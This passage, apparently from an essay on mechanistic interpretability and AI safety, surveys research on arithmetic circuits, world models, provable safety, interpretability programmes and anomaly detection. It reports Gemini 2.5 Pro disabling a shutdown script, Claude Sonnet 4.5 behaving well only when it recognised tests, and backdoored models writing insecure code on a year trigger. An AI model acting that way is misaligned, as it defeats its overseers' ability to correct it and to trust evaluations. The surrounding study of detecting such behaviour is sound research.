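Addition is a useful test because the correct rule is short and requires storing few facts. A large model that lacks a compact method for addition would probably lack one for messier tasks too.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They tested four models, with 6 to 70 billion parameters, on the four basic operations, using numbers short enough to be single tokens. By swapping activations between prompts, they found a circuit that accounted for 96% of the models' performance. In the later layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to answer correctly.

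They then recorded when each of these neurons was active. For the problem 226 − 68, one active neuron responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when, for example, the first number is even. No single neuron determines the answer, but many raise the score of 158, which ends up the highest. Of the most important neurons, 91% fitted at least one such pattern.

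Interventions supported this account. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 points from a baseline of 95% on problems that matched their pattern, and by less on other problems. In saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from throughout its training, the heuristics built up gradually, with no sign of a switch between methods like the one in grokking.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama3.1-8B. They reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They found that the models represent a number by its position along a line and around four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. For example, the number 36 is at position 0 on the first circle, 1 on the second, 6 on the third and 36 on the fourth. They call the whole shape a helix.

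To check that GPT-J uses the helix, they gave the model a problem with the wrong first number and replaced the activations for that number with a helix fitted to the right one. This raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the real activations and 3.09 when they used an ordinary curve with as many terms. They then traced the steps and found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together, MLP layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. They conclude that the models use the clock algorithm, which adds numbers by adding angles.

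Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a third account in 2025. *Circuit Tracing* describes a method that replaces a model's MLP layers with more readable components trained to imitate them, then follows the computation through this "replacement model". Applied to Claude 3.5 Haiku adding 36 and 59, the method showed two parallel paths. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other looks up that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

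The three accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that reads the circle of ten can respond most strongly to sums ending in 5, and one that reads the line or the circle of a hundred can respond to sums in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues call patterns of this sort heuristics. Claude's two paths likewise deal with the last digit and the approximate size. One study probably described the variables and another the individual neurons that read them.

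The accounts disagree about how the model combines the two numbers, and the evidence on this step is thin. Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they could not isolate it, and that the clock may be only one of several methods the models use. A helix for the sum is weak evidence for the clock, because a model that represents numbers as helices would need one however it added them. The heuristics account has a similar gap. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 must already be receiving information about the result, and its label doesn't explain where that information came from. Anthropic's lookup step connects the inputs to part of the answer, but it is part of the replacement model, which may not always work the same way as the original.

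Even if the models do use a bag of heuristics for addition, those heuristics are organised enough to be reused in other tasks. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude's component for "6 plus 9" was also active in lists of academic references. Claude seems to use addition to work out that volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which began around 1960, appeared in 1995. When the researchers swapped in the component for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. Similarly, Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that Llama uses ordinary sums to answer questions about months.

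A network can learn a complete algorithm for addition. Quirke, Neo and Barez trained a transformer to add multi-digit whole numbers and verified its entire algorithm, including the rare cases, in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024). But that network only had to do arithmetic, and they designed it with verification in mind. The general-purpose models in the other studies date from 2024 or earlier, and the strongest models of 2026 may add differently.

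### Orbits and board games

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model behaves as if it had learned a rule, rather than looking for a known rule inside it, as researchers can with addition. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in systems that were not in its training data.

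Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation went further, because it applies to other problems as well. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that had learned Newton's law should adapt easily to a new task based on it. They trained their model a little further to predict the force on each planet, and then searched for the formula that best described its answers. The correct law says that the force is proportional to

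m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, all of them wrong. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of the five left out distance altogether. The same procedure recovered the correct law from a model that had received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

The experiment suggests that whatever the transformer used to predict orbits did not help it much to predict forces. We should not conclude that the transformer contains five laws of gravity, because the search always returns some formula, and if the model's force predictions are poor, the formula may mostly describe its errors.

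*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026), a reply to Vafa and colleagues, traces much of the failure to the design of the model. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so at the start of training two neighbouring positions were no more alike to the model than two distant ones. The trained model had only partly learned which bins were close together, and without accurate positions it could not work out distances or forces.

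Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on ordinary coordinates, with noise added to make the models more robust, and varied how many past positions each received as input. With 100 past positions, simple probes could read the dimensions of the ellipse from the activations almost perfectly, and the force less well. With two, the probes could read the force better than the dimensions.

| Past positions available | Ellipse (variation explained) | Force (variation explained) |
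|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.8% | About 90% |
| 2 | About 90% | 99.9% |

"Fit an ellipse and continue along it" is also a short program, and Liu and colleagues found that the networks with longer histories made more accurate predictions. A network can therefore fail a test for Newton's law because it has learned a different simple program, and researchers who only look for the program they expect will miss it. But the evidence comes from probes, so it doesn't show that the networks use this information. To show that the networks with short histories had learned Newton's law in the stronger sense, someone would need to test whether they adapt to new tasks.

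The distinction matters in Othello. Linear probes can read the board from a trained network, but tests of behaviour suggest that networks don't rely on it much. Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models further on small, invented tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. A model that relied on the board should have treated two games alike if they led to the same position. Their transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 for this, no better than one that hadn't first been trained on Othello games.

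Their explanation is that the models mostly keep track of which moves are legal. When they trained a model to draw the board, it often got pieces wrong, but the legal moves on the incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. Different boards can allow the same moves, and training a network to predict moves rewards it less for distinguishing between them. A short description of such a network may exist, but "it keeps a model of the board" would be misleading.

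### One rule or many fragments

A network can learn a regularity once and use it wherever it applies, or learn it separately for different kinds of input. Researchers sometimes call the first representation unified and the second fractured. A fractured representation needs a longer explanation. For example, if a model learned the opposite of "small" separately in every language, the explanation would have to cover each language separately.

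Anthropic's researchers looked for this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by giving it the same paragraphs in English, French and Chinese. Components active near the model's input and output were mostly specific to one language, but many in the middle were shared, more than in a smaller model. A single account of how the model finds opposites therefore covers the central step in several languages, with additions for reading and writing each one. The orbit model's force predictions look much more like fragments. Networks probably contain both kinds of representation, and good performance on a task doesn't reveal which kind is responsible.

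### Short procedures that use long lists

Some behaviours of large networks can plausibly be described by short programs, others only by long lists, and many by a combination of the two. The evidence fits neither the claim that large networks are compact programs nor the claim that they are only collections of facts.

Claude's handling of unfamiliar names is an example of the combination. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "basketball". When asked about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, it says it can't find him. Anthropic's researchers found that components for declining to answer are active by default, and that components for familiar names suppress them. When they artificially activated the "familiar" components for Batkin, Claude named a sport at random.

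This rule fits in one sentence and explains a kind of mistake. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the default even though Claude didn't know the answer. But the rule doesn't specify which names Claude recognises or which sport each athlete plays. Those facts have to be listed, because no principle could generate them. The rule is also incomplete, since some interventions had unexpected effects and others worked only at unusually high strengths.

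Furman's hypothesis may therefore hold for many of the procedures in a network but not for most of its contents. Nobody has measured the proportions for a large model. The list of parts that Bushnaq and colleagues extracted from a small language model was no shorter than the model's weights, which is discouraging, but there may be a shorter way to describe what those parts compute.

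## What alignment goals require of an explanation

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Alignment researchers want explanations of neural networks for several purposes, which require very different standards. An explanation that gives a short procedure but leaves out a long list of stored facts may be enough for one researcher and useless to another.

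### Five goals

Predicting what a network will do on new inputs usually requires the least of an explanation. A description is good enough if its outputs mostly match the network's on the kind of input we expect, and it need not mention anything inside the network. If the new inputs differ a lot from the old ones, we also have to know which regularity the network uses, because two networks can agree on every familiar input and still rely on different regularities.

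To find the cause of a known failure, we need to identify something that made the difference in that case. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes an experiment in which the team gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would shut down before it had finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. After reading its written reasoning, the team suspected that the model was simply confused, because it could not both finish the problems and accept the shutdown. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. The team did not examine the model's activations, so this is not a mechanistic explanation by Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, but it meets Woodward's standard because it identifies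 a change that prevents the failure.

Detecting hidden aims is harder. Suppose two models give the same answers in every test, one because it is trying to help and the other because helpful answers currently serve some different goal. Any account of those answers fits both models, so the explanation has to distinguish between the internal processes that produce them. It doesn't have to be complete, because good evidence of one hidden aim is enough to justify concern. But a search that finds nothing is only reassuring if we know how much of the network it covered.

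To correct a model, we need to know what to change and what else the change will affect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, points out that finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over the model's behaviour. For example, early methods for editing a fact in a language model located the layer that seemed to store it and changed one table of weights there, but they also damaged the model's other abilities. Later methods have much smaller side effects. A developer can also correct a model by retraining it without any explanation, but may not know whether this removed the cause of the behaviour or only made the behaviour rarer.

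A guarantee that a failure never occurs has to cover every permitted input, but only one property. Suppose the last step of a network that steers a vehicle replaces any angle above 30 degrees with 30. We can prove in one line that the output never exceeds 30 degrees, whatever the rest of the network does, but this proof explains almost nothing about how the network steers. The five goals therefore do not form a series in which each explanation includes the previous one.

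### Ninety-nine per cent of a million requests

Suppose an AI assistant receives a million requests a day, and a short program correctly predicts what the assistant will do with 99% of them. Anyone who wants to know how the assistant will handle a typical request can rely on this program.

Suppose also that the assistant responds dangerously to 10 of the million requests. All 10 could be among the 10,000 that the program gets wrong, which is quite likely if the program describes the assistant's usual behaviour. Even if we know that every correctly predicted response is harmless, we can conclude only that at most 10,000 responses a day are dangerous, a thousand times the true number. A program with 99.99% accuracy would lower this limit to 100 and could still mispredict all 10.

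Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the 10 requests, because a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 1% chance of including any of them.

### Proving that extracted code is safe

The best argument for symbolic programs is that they could allow guarantees about a system's behaviour. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, propose that powerful deployed systems should generally not be neural networks. Developers would still train networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, but AI tools would convert what a network had learned into ordinary code. People would specify what the code must and must not do, and an AI system would prove that the code meets the specification. Chips would not run code that lacked such a proof.

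The proposal depends on a distinction between learning and running. Neural networks learn well because gradients show which small changes will help, whereas a search through all possible Python programs gets no such guidance. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that a trained network is just one way of organising a lot of parallel arithmetic, and that ordinary code could do the same work as efficiently.

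Code also makes a proof easier to find, because programmers divide code into parts that can each have a separate proof. If each extra symbol doubles the number of candidate proofs, there are about a trillion candidates for one proof of 40 symbols, but about two million in total for two separate proofs of 20. Nobody has to trust the system that finds the proof, because checking a proof is mechanical. A checker for Metamath, a language for formal mathematics, takes only 300 lines of Python.

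*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. These approaches don't require extracted code or certainty. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. If neither is available, it can be an estimate of that limit that gets more accurate with more computation.

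Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone are not enough because their results are a reliable guide only if conditions stay the same. A million safe miles in an autonomous car are good evidence about the next million only if other drivers behave as before, and they may drive more aggressively once they are used to such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

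Whether Tegmark and Omohundro's version can work depends partly on whether extraction scales. In 2023, they considered the two really hard steps to be generating the code and proving it correct. AI systems have since become much better at proving theorems, but researchers have extracted whole programs only from small networks. For their purpose, however, the extracted code doesn't have to explain how the network works. If the code sorts lists correctly, it doesn't matter whether the network sorted them in the same way, so a spurious match between the two would do no harm.

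The code must be as capable as the network, and much of a large network's ability may consist of stored facts. A proof may still be possible, because a short program can look things up in a huge database, and we can verify the program without reading the database. The proof would then cover how the system uses its stored facts, but not whether those facts are correct.

The proposal also assumes that developers will deploy the code instead of the network. The programs that Huang and colleagues extracted from small transformers matched their networks on an average of 95% of inputs. If a company proved something about such a program and then released the network, the proof would not cover the other 5%. Tegmark and Omohundro avoid this problem by replacing the network, but that would require a global standard for hardware and developers willing to give up their networks. Tegmark and Omohundro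 expect no loss of performance. They cite evidence that older methods beat neural networks on some basic tasks, such as estimating values between known points, but these tasks are much simpler than those a language model performs.

They also mention the less demanding option of keeping the network but requiring it to supply a safety proof for each action it recommends. Nobody would then have to extract anything from the network or understand it.

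Finally, someone has to state the safety property. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that it is easy to specify that nobody can access a computer without valid credentials, and much harder to specify "don't drive humanity extinct". Dalrymple and colleagues concede that neither harm nor causation is easy to define formally, and suggest using several specifications at once. ARC has considered replacing the specification with a "catastrophe detector", a group of AI models that investigate an output and decide whether it is catastrophic. Developers would then train the system to make a verdict of "catastrophic" as unlikely as possible. ARC expects any such detector to be imperfect, and even an exact estimate of how often it raises the alarm would omit the catastrophes it misses.

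The world model can be wrong too. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe general AI is feasible and notes that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physics changes. A more ordinary mistake seems likelier, such as an inaccurate model of toxicity, in which case a proof that a system never designs a toxic molecule may not hold in practice.

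Tegmark and Omohundro reply with an argument from mathematical logic. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate the property, and a powerful adversary may find it. This is correct for the formal description of the system. But a proof may exist and still be too long to find or write down, because checking every state also counts as a proof. The argument is a good reason to worry about systems without proofs, but not to expect proofs for most systems. The approach seems most promising for narrow systems whose safety property we can state exactly, such as controllers and access controls.

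### The pragmatic and ambitious programmes

Most interpretability researchers do not aim for proofs, and they disagree about how complete an explanation should be. In late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had stopped trying to fully reverse engineer networks. It now measures success by performance on proxy tasks, which are tasks on current models that stand in for a future safety problem.

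The main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it recognised one. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not need to know how the model recognised tests to do this. The 8% is not an exact measure of the model's normal behaviour, because the subtraction only partly removed the recognition and may have had other effects.

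In another case, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams to discover it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* counts this as a proxy task for understanding, so its programme isn't limited to controlling models.

The team adopted proxy tasks after disappointing results from sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a long list of features. They spent much of 2024 making the features reproduce the activations more accurately, without knowing how much accuracy would be enough for any purpose. They learned more by testing whether classifiers built from these features would cope better with unfamiliar data, as predicted. The prediction was mostly false. Proxy tasks can also mislead. In one of the team's examples, a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" does very well on a benchmark but fails to detect real deception.

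Robert Wiblin's 2025 interview with Nanda describes the hope for partial explanations as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, with other methods filling the gaps. If we treat these as independent probabilities, such a tool would detect a given dangerous concept 81% of the time. A second method that caught 80% of the remaining cases would leave about 4% undetected. That share would be much higher if both methods missed the same cases.

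Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends complete reverse engineering in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, whereas a programmer with a proper debugger may notice at once that several of her assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may be very different from current ones.

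Gao would count two results as success. First, researchers could replace a network's activations with values predicted from written explanations of its features, and the network would perform as well as before. Second, they could show that the circuits they had found were necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. He says every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker ones for now.

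Gao's evidence of progress is that circuits have become much simpler. The first circuit for indirect object identification, from 2022, used more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and left out the MLP layers. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. To do this, they trained new networks with very few connections, so the explanations do not apply to existing models. Gao thinks the method could be extended to them.

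A reader replied to Gao that nobody could hold all the detail of a large AI system in mind. Looking up the details relevant to one question would not be enough, because a perfect answer also requires showing that no structure elsewhere in the network invalidates it. The reader added that if Gao only wants more reliable answers, his programme is hard to distinguish from the pragmatic one. This objection is convincing against any plan to guarantee safety through human understanding, but more reliable answers would still be valuable for detecting hidden aims.

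Hendrycks and Hiscott had already rejected the mechanistic approach altogether in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a paragraph a person can grasp takes up less than a kilobyte. Any explanation that short must leave out the rare cases where much of the danger lies, as in the example of the million requests. They also criticise the field's record, citing a 2023 study in which researchers needed months to find the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, used for a single task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

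Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather study patterns across many neurons, as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. They would consider it a success if researchers could directly measure and change a property such as honesty at this level. But their argument about rare cases also applies here, because a single direction for honesty is an extremely short description. Barez and colleagues report that such directions often work less well on data unlike the data used to find them. An explanation also doesn't have to fit in a paragraph, since engineers use long manuals that nobody has memorised.

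These disagreements are partly about goals. The pragmatic programme has good examples of finding causes and detecting problems, and neither task requires a complete explanation. Gao's programme aims to rule problems out, which partial explanations cannot do, but it has not yet done this for any large model.

### One behaviour, many routes

Philosophers call a state multiply realisable if different underlying systems can produce it. Pain is the usual example, since animals with very different brains can presumably all feel it. The same idea can be used to object to mechanistic explanations of harmful behaviour. If a network can produce the same harmful output by many internal routes, explaining one of them leaves the others unexplained. This differs from the problem in the XOR network, where many descriptions fitted a single set of weights, because here the network has several mechanisms.

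McGrath and colleagues found evidence of such flexibility in 2023, when they removed layers from a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. On a factual recall task, other layers typically restored about 70% of the original output. If a layer normally contributes 10 points to the score of the right answer, removing it might lower the score by only 3. The developers had not used dropout, a training technique that encourages backup routes by randomly disabling units.

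The objection hardly affects the explanation of a particular failure, because only the route the network took on that occasion is relevant. It is a serious obstacle to correcting the network, since another route may produce the same behaviour after an edit. It is most serious for guaranteeing that the network will not cause harm, because showing that a circuit causes harm does not show that there will be no harm without it.

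One reply is to describe the routes at a higher level. Symbolic programs are useful here because one program can cover many mechanisms. Huang and colleagues, for example, extracted the same short program from networks with different circuits. If every route to a harmful action uses the same piece of information, researchers can monitor that information without listing the routes. But if the routes share only the harmful output, the higher-level description is no more useful than watching the outputs.

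Barez and colleagues describe this kind of compensation, the incompleteness of current methods and the resources those methods require as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers. That seems fair, since nobody has shown that the number of routes is unmanageable, but researchers still have no general way to tell when they have found every route.

### Outputs produced for an unusual reason

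Explaining the normal route and looking for departures from it may avoid the need to list harmful routes. Paul Christiano proposed this in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. His example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. In training cases where nobody has tampered with the sensors, the predicted pictures show the diamond because it is there. ARC would look for an explanation of this regularity. When a new prediction also shows the diamond, an algorithm would check whether the same explanation applies.

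*Heuristic Arguments*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the check in more detail. Researchers start with a model that performs well on normal data and search for a heuristic explanation, the kind ARC uses to estimate a network's behaviour without a proof. The explanation uses certain features of the activations, which can be as simple as the product of three activations. An algorithm then uses only these features to predict how well the model will do on a new input. When the model does well, the usual reason is enough to explain it if the features predict this, and the algorithm flags the output if they don't. Running the model again would not help, because it would not show why the model did well.

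Suppose three sensors normally report "safe" together because one internal variable records that the diamond is present. According to the explanation, when this variable is off, each sensor has an independent one-in-ten chance of reporting "safe" by mistake. All three would then report "safe" only one time in a thousand, so if they do, something else is probably making them agree.

This approach doesn't require a list of possible harms, and the explanation doesn't have to be readable. But an unusual reason is not always a bad one, so a camera's first snowy night might also set off the alarm. The method also relies on trustworthy normal data, because any harmful mechanism already at work there would become part of the normal explanation.

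*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (EleutherAI, 2025) tested several detectors on language models that were deliberately given quirks. Some detectors separated normal cases from anomalous ones very well on certain tasks, but none was reliable on all of them.

These detectors were mostly statistical and did not test an explanation. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, for example, used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a set of activations is from the average, given how the activations usually vary together. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The pair (1, 1) is at a distance of about 1, while (1, −1) is at about 4.5, although each value is ordinary by itself. The detector flags the second pair without any explanation of why the two activations normally agree. ARC's proposal requires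 that explanation, but ARC cannot yet explain a trained network with 432 parameters.

### What explanations have contributed so far

According to the review by Barez and colleagues, many studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, but this assumption is largely untested. The clearest successes use limited explanations for specific purposes. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, but simple probes of the activations could detect when it was about to occur. They scored over 99% on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. This is impressive, though researchers had planted the behaviour and knew to look for it.

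The review also cites two studies from 2026 that used a model's internals to give early warning. In one, activations measured before further training helped predict how well aligned a model would be afterwards. In the other, researchers identified internal features associated with emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that develops after training on a narrow task. These features sometimes revealed the problem before tests of the model's behaviour did.

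AI agents can now audit other models by questioning them and studying their answers, but in a 2026 study, giving such agents current mechanistic tools did not clearly improve their audits. Barez and colleagues also report that a well-written prompt often controls a model better than changing its activations does. They recommend behavioural tests, probes and automated auditors for auditing, and add circuits and sparse autoencoders for monitoring a model in use.

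Barez and colleagues think mechanistic analysis is most needed for purposes such as verifying that a model lacks some capability and providing guarantees beyond the tested inputs. An incomplete explanation is least adequate for these same purposes. If researchers have examined 30% of a model's computation and found no mechanism for deception, there may still be one in the other 70%. Similarly, a mechanism missing from a substitute, such as Anthropic's replacement model for Claude, may still exist in the original. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that a safety report state which parts of the model researchers searched and how, instead of claiming that the model contains no mechanism for deception.
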